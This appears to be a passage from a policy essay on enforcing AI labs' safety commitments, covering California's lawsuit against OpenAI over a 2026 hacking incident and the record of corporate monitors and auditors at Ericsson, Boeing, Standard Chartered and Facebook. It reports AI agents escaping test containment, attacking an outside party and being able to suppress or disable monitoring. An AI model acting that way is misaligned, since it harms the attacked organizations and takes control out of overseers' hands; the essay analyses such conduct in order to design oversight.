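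The older laws avoid those problems and also cover statements about commitments that are not legally binding. To win on the fraud charge, the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. If OpenAI told the public that it tested models under constant oversight when it did not, the state can sue over that statement even if the relevant policy was entirely voluntary. A court could therefore make findings about the Preparedness Framework, which no AI law requires OpenAI to follow.

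But a finding of deception is different from a finding of breach. A company might break a rule in its framework without misleading anyone, for example if it disclosed the lapse immediately, or keep every rule and still mislead the public about how much protection the rules gave. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI complied with its framework will have to read the court's reasoning, not just the result.

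The nuisance claim is weaker, because the attack is over and its known victims were particular organizations. The state answers that the danger continues, because any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk if OpenAI loses control again. A judge who accepted this would be treating the way a lab tests its models as a hazard in itself, like a factory that keeps leaking.

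### What the state wants and how OpenAI answers

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Headwaters Wire reports that the state counted roughly 17,600 separate actions by the attacking agents, which would bring the penalties to $88 million at the same rate. The court could also count misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants,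 at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objects that the state seems to have singled out the company for a problem that all the major labs have found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. He has also said that most of the incidents OpenAI identified were of low severity, with little or no impact. None of this directly answers the charge that OpenAI broke its own policies, though the company may have a fuller defense to present in court.

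The case had barely begun by early December. Bot Mutiny found no report of a ruling or a formal response from OpenAI in the first day's coverage, and California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. A legal nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI in the same court under the state's computer crime law, a suit OpenAI calls completely without merit.

### The subpoena and the invitation

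Surprisingly, the dispute extends to access to information, which should be a public authority's great advantage. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI had sent his office little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has decided who is right.

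If the state's account is accurate, METR's invited investigators got far more information in six days, including the agents' unedited reasoning, than the attorney general got in nearly seven weeks. A company has good reason to be more open with investigators it invites, because it can set limits for them and redact their report, while anything it gives a prosecutor may become evidence against it.

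The comparison does not show that legal compulsion fails, because a subpoena only begins the process, and OpenAI will find it much harder to refuse a judge's order than an attorney general's letter. The state also has a claim to "the full universe of incidents", whereas METR agreed to a narrow scope. But compulsion is slow, and OpenAI's lawyers will dispute each step.

### Politics and selective enforcement

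An attorney general is an elected politician, and suing an unpopular technology company is good publicity. Bonta's office titled its press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes how he promoted the suit in his weekly newsletter. OpenAI's complaint that he singled it out has some basis, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have also said their models carried out similar attacks.

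Still, the attorney general only brings the case; a judge decides it, and a prosecutor's motives do not weaken the evidence. Concern about the break-in is also bipartisan. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition of states demanding that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who speak up and stop the testing until it could show the testing was safe, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several labs, including Anthropic, and it is reasonable to start with OpenAI because its agents spent two and a half days attacking an outside party.

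The greater political risk is probably that an attorney general does nothing. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so one official can leave a breach unpunished without explaining why. Ordinary investigations need the kind of secrecy that the office kept about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but that secrecy means the public cannot tell whether the state examined the accusation and rejected it or never investigated, and OpenAI is not publicly cleared.

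### Delay

Courts are slow compared with AI labs. Almost four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in and Bonta's suit, and in that time OpenAI trained, tested and released GPT-6 Astra. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again from September 25 to October 1. The pause ended the day after the state served its subpoena.

A trial could take years. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. If a case about the models of 2026 took as long, it would end in 2045, when those models would be long obsolete.

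A judge can act sooner with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the trial. The state would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order, which is difficult when the evidence is technical and the company holds most of it. The Commission can order a model off the market without waiting for a European court, although it would normally talk to the developer first. For most breaches, a public authority will act after the model is released. It can still punish the company and settle what a rule means, but a board or somebody already inside the company would have to stop the release.

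### Punishing candor

The state's case relies partly on material OpenAI chose to publish. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other labs will have noticed, and a company that expects its safety research to appear in a complaint may do less of it or ask its lawyers to edit it.

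But voluntary disclosure was already selective, if the figures of 80 and 27 are right. SB 53 also makes some disclosure compulsory, so labs cannot stop disclosing altogether. It requires them to keep the unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years. A sensible enforcer would treat prompt and full disclosure as a reason for leniency. SB 53 leaves room for this by tying penalties to severity, but it does not guarantee leniency to a company that confesses, and a general counsel would want that guarantee.

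### Rules that companies write for themselves

SB 53 is a weak test of safety because it judges each developer against a framework the developer wrote itself. It may be impossible to prove that a lab violated a vague framework, and a lab that writes a detailed one takes on legal risk that its vaguer competitors avoid. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, which might have exposed the vaguest frameworks. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

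Supporters can reply that a public duty to keep even a modest promise is better than none, and that legislators can raise the standard once they have seen what companies write. The EU already has its own standard. In California, the Unfair Competition Law also discourages a company from writing a weak framework and then boasting about its safety. The drawback is that a lab can protect itself just as well by promising less in public.

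### Expertise

The lawyers and judges who would decide these cases are not AI researchers. Bonta and the eight colleagues named with him on the complaint are lawyers. A single judge will probably decide most of the case, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. That judge may have to determine whether a test environment was secure enough for a model whose abilities surprised its developer.

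Courts regularly deal with unfamiliar technical subjects, including drug trials, bridge failures and patents on computer chips. Each side calls experts, and a California judge can appoint a neutral one. The state can also draw on outside experts' work before it sues. Its figures for the number of agents in the attack match those that METR's investigators published in August. According to The Criterion AI, a blog, Bonta has also said his office is "beefing up" its own knowledge of AI through a new accountability program.

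Experts can explain to a judge what went wrong in July. An injunction is harder for a judge to oversee because it concerns what OpenAI does next. If the court orders OpenAI to keep its agents contained, somebody will have to examine the test environments month after month, as the models change, and tell the judge whether they still contain the agents.

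## The case for a monitor placed inside the company

Judges and prosecutors can already check on a company month after month by placing a monitor inside it. Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli (2019), in *The Guide to Monitorships*, trace the idea to the sixteenth century, when English courts began appointing special masters to audit accounts and hold hearings on a judge's behalf. Between 1982 and 2004, the US Justice Department brought at least 20 civil racketeering cases against labor unions, and in almost all of them the court appointed an outsider to oversee reforms.

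Monitors came to corporations in the 1990s. In 1994, Prudential Securities settled a criminal investigation into its marketing of an oil and gas fund by accepting an "independent ombudsman" for three years. The ombudsman sat on Prudential's board and sent prosecutors quarterly reports on any crimes or other serious improprieties. Prudential also had to run a hotline for anonymous complaints from staff.

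### Monitors ordered by judges and monitors agreed with prosecutors

A judge who has ruled against a company can appoint someone to watch it carry out the judgment. Khanna's *The corporate monitor* traces this power to the courts' inherent authority to appoint helpers and to a federal rule on special masters. Most corporate monitors instead get their authority from a settlement the company reaches with prosecutors before any verdict.

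The settlement may be a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company keeps its promises, or a non-prosecution agreement, in which they agree not to file charges if the company complies. It may also be a consent decree, which a judge enters as a court order, so the monitor answers to the judge.

| | Ordered by a judge | Agreed with prosecutors |
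|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | A judgment or consent decree | A deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement |
| Who chooses the monitor | The judge, often from names the parties suggest | Prosecutors, usually from the company's nominees |
| Who gets the reports | The judge, and often the public | Prosecutors and the company, usually in confidence |
| Who declares a breach | The judge, after hearing both sides | Prosecutors |
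| What the company risks | Contempt of court or a stricter order | Prosecution |

Guilty pleas fall in between, because prosecutors negotiate the terms but a judge can reject them. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) covers both monitors that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division picks itself and candidates it recommends to a court or probation office.

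The difference affects how well one monitorship serves as evidence about another. The Boeing and Ericsson cases concern settlements with prosecutors, and so does nearly all of the Justice Department's written policy. In 2013, a federal judge found that Apple had conspired to fix e-book prices and imposed a monitor who answered to that judge. Monitors who oversee police departments under consent decrees also answer to a judge. Their public reports are weak evidence of how candid a monitor would be in a confidential report to prosecutors.

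### How a monitorship runs

*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) contains the fullest current instructions for monitors agreed with prosecutors. Matthew Galeotti wrote it when he headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The process starts with a crime that the company has admitted or that prosecutors believe they can prove. Prosecutors then consider how likely the crime is to recur and harm US interests, whether another regulator already supervises the company, and how well the company's own controls work. They may not impose a monitor as a punishment.

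The company nominates three to five candidates and identifies its first choice. Each candidate must certify that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no financial interest in it. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one to a standing committee that includes an ethics official. The head of the Criminal Division reviews the committee's choice, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve it. The parties aim to finish within 60 business days of signing the settlement.

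The settlement defines the monitor's mandate and sets a term, often three years. In a typical foreign-bribery settlement, the monitor can read the company's documents, visit its offices and interview its employees, though the company may withhold material protected by attorney-client privilege. The mandate has to fit the misconduct, so a monitor appointed because a company paid bribes has no general license to inspect its factories. Companies and monitors often argue about what the mandate covers.

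Next, the monitor writes a work plan and a budget for the whole monitorship, including how many people and hours it will need. Galeotti requires a cap on hourly rates and has prosecutors approve a new cost estimate before each phase of the review. The company, the monitor and the government must meet at least twice a year.

After each phase, the monitor reports on what the company is doing and recommends changes. The company can object. Suppose a monitor at OpenAI recommended that a person watch every cyber evaluation live. OpenAI might reply that this was too expensive and instead propose an automated system that can shut the test down. Galeotti tells prosecutors that such an objection is not necessarily a sign of bad faith, and that they should not treat a monitor's reasonable requests as intrusions. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to the prosecutors.

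The monitorship normally lasts for a set term. In foreign-bribery cases, the monitor's last task is usually to certify whether the company's compliance program is reasonably designed to prevent and detect further violations. Prosecutors can extend the term if the company is behind, or end it early if they think the monitor is no longer needed.

### Changes in Justice Department policy

Federal prosecutors have been considerably more willing to ask for a monitor under some Justice Department leaders than under others. Craig Morford, the acting deputy attorney general, issued the basic principles on monitors in March 2008. That month, Congress held a hearing on a monitorship worth tens of millions of dollars that a federal prosecutor had given to the firm of his former boss, John Ashcroft. Morford told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits to the company and the public against the cost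 and the effect on the business, and he required committees to vet the candidates.

In October 2018, Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, issued a memo that made monitors harder to impose. A summary on JD Supra described it as a significant shift, under which prosecutors would require monitors "only when clearly warranted".

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco reversed course in October 2021, telling prosecutors to apply no presumption for or against a monitor. She added detail in a second memo in 2022. Her general advice was to favor a monitor where there was a demonstrated need and a clear benefit. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) turned her approach into ten factors, including whether senior managers had ignored the misconduct and whether the company had tested its controls. It also barred companies from hiring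 their monitor for three years after the monitorship ends, up from two.

Galeotti's memo of May 12, 2025 replaced Polite's and cut the period back to two years. It kept Morford's principles but emphasized cost and what Galeotti called "monitor overreach" much more. It requires prosecutors to consider whether consultants and auditors the company hired voluntarily make a monitor unnecessary. They must also consider what a monitor would add to the certification that company leaders already sign, under penalty of law, at the end of every settlement.

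The department also began reviewing all its existing monitorships, according to Mondaq. Six months later, Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reported that some had ended early and others remained in place.

Prosecutors have since rarely used monitors. Tonolli (2026), in *Takeaways From The DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year In Review*, reports that the Criminal Division's Fraud Section settled with 12 companies in 2025 and imposed a monitor on none of them. As a senior official in the section that year, Tonolli was well placed to know, but one year of settlements is a small sample.

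On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice adopted a single policy for all its corporate criminal cases. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that prosecutors will not require a monitor for a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully, but they keep their discretion over other companies. The department's *Corporate Enforcement* page still listed Galeotti's memo in September 2026. A month later, Appel's *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (2026) reported that the department's Corporate Enforcement Section would oversee whether companies comply with their criminal settlements, so government lawyers will do some of this checking themselves.

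The latest change came on December 3, 2026, when the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", its term for AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies should be ready to explain what their AI systems are authorized to do and how managers learn of incidents. But the guidance creates no new legal duties, and the department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI.

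One of the officials announcing the guidance praised companies that "welcome independent testing". Since Galeotti also counts voluntary outside help as a reason not to impose a monitor, a lab that already has evaluators in its offices could make a good argument against a federal monitor.

### Ericsson's breach

A monitor usually supplies evidence and an opinion, and someone with public authority decides whether the company has broken its agreement. Under Morford's principles, if a company rejects a recommendation, the monitor or the company should tell the government, which may consider the refusal when deciding whether the company has met its obligations.

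Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, had a monitor when prosecutors found that it had breached its deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. In December 2019, it had agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle American foreign-bribery cases, including a criminal penalty of about $520 million. The deferred prosecution agreement also required it to accept a monitor for three years.

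In October 2021, the department told Ericsson that it had breached the agreement by failing to provide certain documents and information. In March 2022, it told Ericsson that it had also disclosed too little about an internal investigation into its business in Iraq. On March 2, 2023, the department announced that Ericsson would plead guilty to the charges suspended in 2019 and pay more than $206 million in additional penalties. By then, the monitor's term had been extended by a year, to June 2024.

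Prosecutors made all of those decisions. The department's announcement also said that Ericsson had failed in duties it owed to the prosecutors themselves, by not telling them everything it knew about bribery schemes in Djibouti and China and not promptly reporting the evidence from Iraq. The monitor's job was to examine the company's compliance program, and the department did not credit the monitor with discovering the breach. Journalists had published a leaked internal report on Iraq days before the second notice. The case is therefore weak evidence that monitors detect breaches, although it shows that a company with a monitor can still be prosecuted for a breach.

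### Boeing's breach and the monitor it never had

Boeing had no monitor when prosecutors found that it had breached its deferred prosecution agreement. They had charged the company with conspiring to deceive the regulators who assessed a flight-control system involved in two 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021, they suspended the charge under the three-year agreement, which was worth just over $2.5 billion. Boeing paid a fine of $243.6 million, and the rest went to compensate airlines and the victims' families.

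The agreement required Boeing to strengthen its program for preventing and detecting fraud. Prosecutors decided against a monitor, partly because Boeing had promised to meet them at least every quarter and send them a yearly report on its own progress. They therefore depended largely on the company for their information.

The agreement expired in January 2024, within days of a panel blowing out of a 737 Max 9 in flight, as Courthouse News noted in *Feds say Boeing violated $2.5 billion settlement over 737 Max crashes*. Prosecutors then had six months to decide whether Boeing had complied. On May 14, the Department of Justice (2024) told Judge Reed O'Connor in a letter that it had "determined that Boeing breached its obligations" by failing to design, implement and enforce the anti-fraud program throughout its operations.

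The two-page letter lists the clauses Boeing was accused of breaking but contains no evidence. Boeing had 30 days to explain itself to the prosecutors, who would consider the explanation before deciding whether to prosecute. AVweb's *DOJ Files Court Letter Citing Boeing For Settlement Violations* reports that Boeing maintained it had honored the agreement, but nobody independent had to rule on which side was right.

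A monitor might have helped both sides. Prosecutors declared the breach only after the three-year term had ended. A monitor could have warned them years earlier, in a first report, that the program was inadequate. If the program was better than prosecutors thought, Boeing could have cited an outsider's record of it. Neither benefit was certain, because monitors miss things too.

In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, and this time the deal included an independent monitor for three years. Judge O'Connor rejected it on December 5. He objected to a clause that tied the monitor's selection to the department's commitment to diversity and inclusion, standard wording that Polite's memo had told companies to expect. He also objected that the deal sidelined the court. The government would choose the monitor and receive the reports, and the judge could not treat Boeing's failure to follow the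 monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as a violation of its probation.

The judge had wanted more control over the monitor, but Boeing ended up without one. According to the Department of Justice's case page, prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on May 29, 2025, 17 days after Galeotti's memo, and asked the court to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reports that the agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor.

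Boeing also promised $1.1 billion, made up of a new fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families, and $455 million to be spent on its own compliance, safety and quality programs. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that later heard the case, summarized the whole amount as fines.

Some of the families objected and asked for a special prosecutor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Judge O'Connor still dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. FlightGlobal quotes him as agreeing with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for passenger safety. But he concluded that he could not refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors.

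The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026, and declined to rehear the case on May 26, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

So prosecutors declared the breach, negotiated the consequence, and then replaced it with a milder one that the judge disliked but could not stop. If an AI lab accepted a monitor under a similar agreement, the prosecutors in office at the time would decide how much the monitor's findings mattered. A new administration would find it much harder to ignore a monitor who reported to a judge under a court order.

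### What a monitor could do at an AI lab

The strongest case for a monitor is that no one else who might judge a lab would have both daily access to it and the backing of public authority. Suppose California won its lawsuit against OpenAI, or OpenAI settled, and the judge ordered the company to keep its agents contained during tests and appointed a monitor to check that it did. The monitor would need a team of AI evaluators and investigators, with standing access to test logs, the agents' written reasoning, incident reports and staff.

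A monitoring team inside OpenAI might have recognized the trouble in 2026 much sooner. Different groups at the company saw warning signs in May and June without recognizing what they meant. The monitoring team's job would have been to look for connections between those signs. It might have misread the signs, as OpenAI's staff did, but unlike the staff, it would not have been trying to finish the evaluation.

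An engineer who thought in June that the test should stop could complain to a manager, but a monitor could ask OpenAI to stop the test and, if OpenAI refused, tell the judge the same day. The judge could order a halt while both sides argued, and OpenAI would risk contempt if it carried on.

Public authority would matter just as much for access. METR's investigators could not look beyond the dates OpenAI had agreed to, but a monitor who found that the intrusion had continued after those dates could ask the judge to widen the mandate. A monitor working inside the company would also know which logs existed, which is hard for a lawyer drafting a subpoena to work out from outside.

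A monitor would also be useful in disputes over wording. If a court order had required OpenAI to follow its disputed clause on misalignment safeguards, a monitor who read the draft system card for GPT-5.3-Codex could have asked the judge to interpret the clause before the release. The judge would have needed to decide quickly, but courts do hear urgent disputes within days.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle for a monitor inside the company than for an outside auditor. The monitor could examine a jailbreak or a training method without publishing it, and the judge, not the company, could decide how much of a report to seal. Staff could also use a hotline like Prudential's to take complaints outside management.

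OpenAI has already accepted part of this arrangement by letting outside evaluators work inside the company in its November pilot, so the practical problems of desks, clearances and log access are evidently solvable. But the pilot has no judge or regulator who receives the findings and can act on them.

There are serious objections to a monitorship. It would occupy some of the few qualified evaluators for years. Staff may speak less freely to someone who reports to a court. A monitor who spends three years among engineers may come to share their view of which risks are acceptable. *Third Party and Appointed Monitorships* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on compliance, describes the regulation of monitors as sparse and suggests that monitors' concern for their own reputations may be the most effective limit on both overreach and capture.

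It is also uncertain how much monitors improve companies' conduct. The law professor Todd Haugh and the compliance adviser Hui Chen complain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships* that the field has no agreed definition of success. A lab's monitor would have an advantage, because some results are measurable. The monitor could count how many agents escaped a test environment each quarter, or run the same attacks against the lab's defenses every month.

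### Monitors arrive after the violation

The main limitation of monitors is that they usually arrive too late to prevent the first breach. A court or prosecutor normally appoints one only after a company has lost a case, admitted wrongdoing or settled an accusation. That delay may be tolerable for bribery or accounting fraud, since a company can pay back money, but it is much less tolerable when the commitments are meant to prevent catastrophes.

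Breaking a safety framework is also not a federal crime by itself. Prosecutors would need another offense, such as lying to investors about the framework, before they could negotiate a monitor. Smalley reports that under the December guidance, unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. SB 53 provides for fines but not monitors, so California would probably have to get a monitor through its Unfair Competition Law, as part of a settlement or an injunction.

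Even a company that settles promptly goes some weeks without supervision. Galeotti's target for choosing a monitor is 60 business days, or about twelve weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra less than twelve weeks apart. The monitor's mandate will cover the old violation, so a monitor appointed to watch OpenAI's cyber tests might have no right to examine its safeguards against biological weapons.

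Legislators could avoid the delay by requiring inspectors in every large lab before anything goes wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors on site full time at American nuclear power plants. A lab could also invite a monitor, but without a court order or settlement it could choose the monitor, set the terms and end the arrangement whenever it liked.

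## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the examiner

A lab that hires its own auditor or monitor also decides whether to rehire it. Defenders of this arrangement say the examiner's need to protect its reputation will keep it honest. Its approval is worth buying only if outsiders believe it, so covering for one client would endanger its income from all the others. Critics reply that an examiner could lose the client immediately for reporting a violation but might never be caught hiding one, so the client's money will influence its findings.

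The two sides disagree mainly about how often bad reports are discovered. An examiner benefits from being honest if outsiders can eventually check its findings against the facts, but otherwise it may do better with a reputation among clients for being easy to deal with.

Credit ratings suggest that who pays the examiner may matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But the two agencies could differ in many ways besides who pays them. Duflo and colleagues ran a much cleaner test on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

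### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a certified private auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The system had formal safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

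Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 at all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

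- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

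Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

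| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat checks did. The new system narrowed that gap by 23 points, so false "compliant" readings fell by about 80 percent.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The overall difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

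The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was only slightly over.

### Which part of the reform worked

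Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a single package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. But the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. Extra income alone does not explain the improvement either, since a richer firm could have improved its work everywhere.

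The accuracy bonus probably helped. Auditors' reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the bonus cannot explain the whole effect, because auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat checks helped too. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately when one of their readings had recently been checked.

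The experiment did not isolate the effect of random assignment or of central payment, the two changes that meant factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent them. Checks alone would be weak if factories could still reward leniency with another contract. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking readings.

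The argument is convincing. The Gujarat experiment shows that the usual arrangement can fail badly and that a combined reform can fix most of the problem, but it doesn't prove that the client must not pay. The experiment also counts against relying on rotation, since the old system already had a three-year limit.

People who think reputation keeps auditors honest can point out that Gujarat's audit market was crowded and cheap, with 42 firms in the first year. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should work better where a few prominent firms dominate, but they think recent American history shows that it is not enough without supervision. Bank consulting in New York is a good test of this, because the firms there were prominent and charged a great deal for their independence.

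### Three examiners at Standard Chartered

Standard Chartered, a London-based bank, handles dollar payments for foreign customers through its New York branch. In 2004, state and federal regulators required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls against money laundering, and the bank hired a consulting arm of Deloitte. New York's Department of Financial Services later found that Deloitte had removed a recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*. The deleted passage discussed how banks could manipulate payment messages to evade controls.

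Standard Chartered did something very similar from 2001 to 2007, when it removed or left out details that would have identified Iranian customers in payments worth about $250 billion. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012) accused Deloitte of intentionally omitting critical information. The order quotes a Deloitte partner's email about drafting "the watered-down version" (passage reproduced in Fulcrum, 2012).

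The settlement with Deloitte in June 2013 was milder than the accusation. The department found no evidence that Deloitte had known of Standard Chartered's violations or helped to conceal them, but it did find that Deloitte had given the bank confidential reports about other clients. Deloitte paid $10 million and accepted a one-year suspension from consulting at banks the department regulates.

The second examiner was Promontory, a consulting firm that advertised its credibility with regulators. The bank's lawyers hired it in 2010 to identify payments that might have broken sanctions. Promontory's chief operating officer later testified that law firms recommended it because "our brand stands for more independence than theirs does". Promontory earned $54.5 million from the project and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014.

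The department's *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) describes how the firm softened its findings. Promontory wrote in a draft that certain transactions "should be called to the attention of authorities". After the bank's lawyer suggested something "slightly less alarming", it wrote in the final report that they "may be of interest". It included a timeline for the bank's Jersey branch, where possible violations were falling, but left out timelines for Dubai, where they had risen more than eightfold in three years. One analyst wrote that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

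Promontory had a respectable explanation for some of the edits. Its staff testified that the bank's lawyers had asked them to avoid the word "violations" because it resembled a federal legal term and consultants should not make legal judgments. The missing Dubai timelines are harder to explain. The firm disputed the department's findings and accused it of overreach (Zagaris, 2016), but within weeks it settled for $15 million and agreed not to take on certain new work for six months (Fox Business, *NY state bank regulator, consultant Promontory reach settlement agreement*). The department had relied partly on Promontory's work when it settled with the bank in 2012.

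Under that settlement, the bank paid $340 million and accepted a monitor. The department chose the monitor itself, as an American Banker opinion piece, *Monitoring Standard Chartered Means Dumping Big Audit Firms*, had urged. The monitor reported directly to the department, according to *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered* (2012).

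The monitor used historical data to test the rules that the bank's software used to flag suspicious payments. Many of the rules contained errors or were incomplete, so the software had missed a significant number of risky transactions. The bank had not noticed because it had not tested the system adequately. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank To Suspend Dollar Clearing For High-Risk Clients* (2014) credits the monitor with the discovery. The bank paid another $300 million, suspended some of its dollar business and kept the monitor for two more years.

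The bank probably paid for all three examiners, since the department's August 2012 order had required a monitor at the bank's expense. Unlike the consultants, the monitor was appointed by the regulator and reported its findings directly to it. This suggests that who chooses the examiner matters more than who pays.

But this was not an experiment, since the monitor tested a working system while Promontory classified old payments under disputed legal rules. And nearly all the evidence comes from the department, which had reason to praise its own monitor and to blame consultants whose reports had misled it.

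An independent examiner can still miss violations outside its mandate, as this monitor did. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019) found that the bank had processed illegal payments for Iranian customers until July 2014, well into the monitor's term, and imposed a further penalty of $180 million. The monitor's task was to evaluate money-laundering controls in New York, but the payments began with faxes and online requests to the bank, many of them through Dubai.

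### PwC's assessments of Facebook

Facebook's experience suggests that a regulator needs to do more than approve the company's choice. In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC, subject to the commission's approval, and paid it.

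PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. During that period, Facebook learned that a quiz app's developer had passed data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public didn't learn the scale of the leak until 2018.

An assessor can honestly reach a wrong conclusion if it tests the controls a company describes and doesn't look for missing ones, so it would be unfair to assume that PwC shaded its opinion to please Facebook. The commission's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which included a $5 billion penalty, addressed the risk of such mistakes by requiring the assessor to gather and test its own evidence without relying primarily on management's assertions, and by barring Facebook from misleading the assessor. It also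 let the commission remove an assessor.

### Choosing and paying an AI lab's examiner

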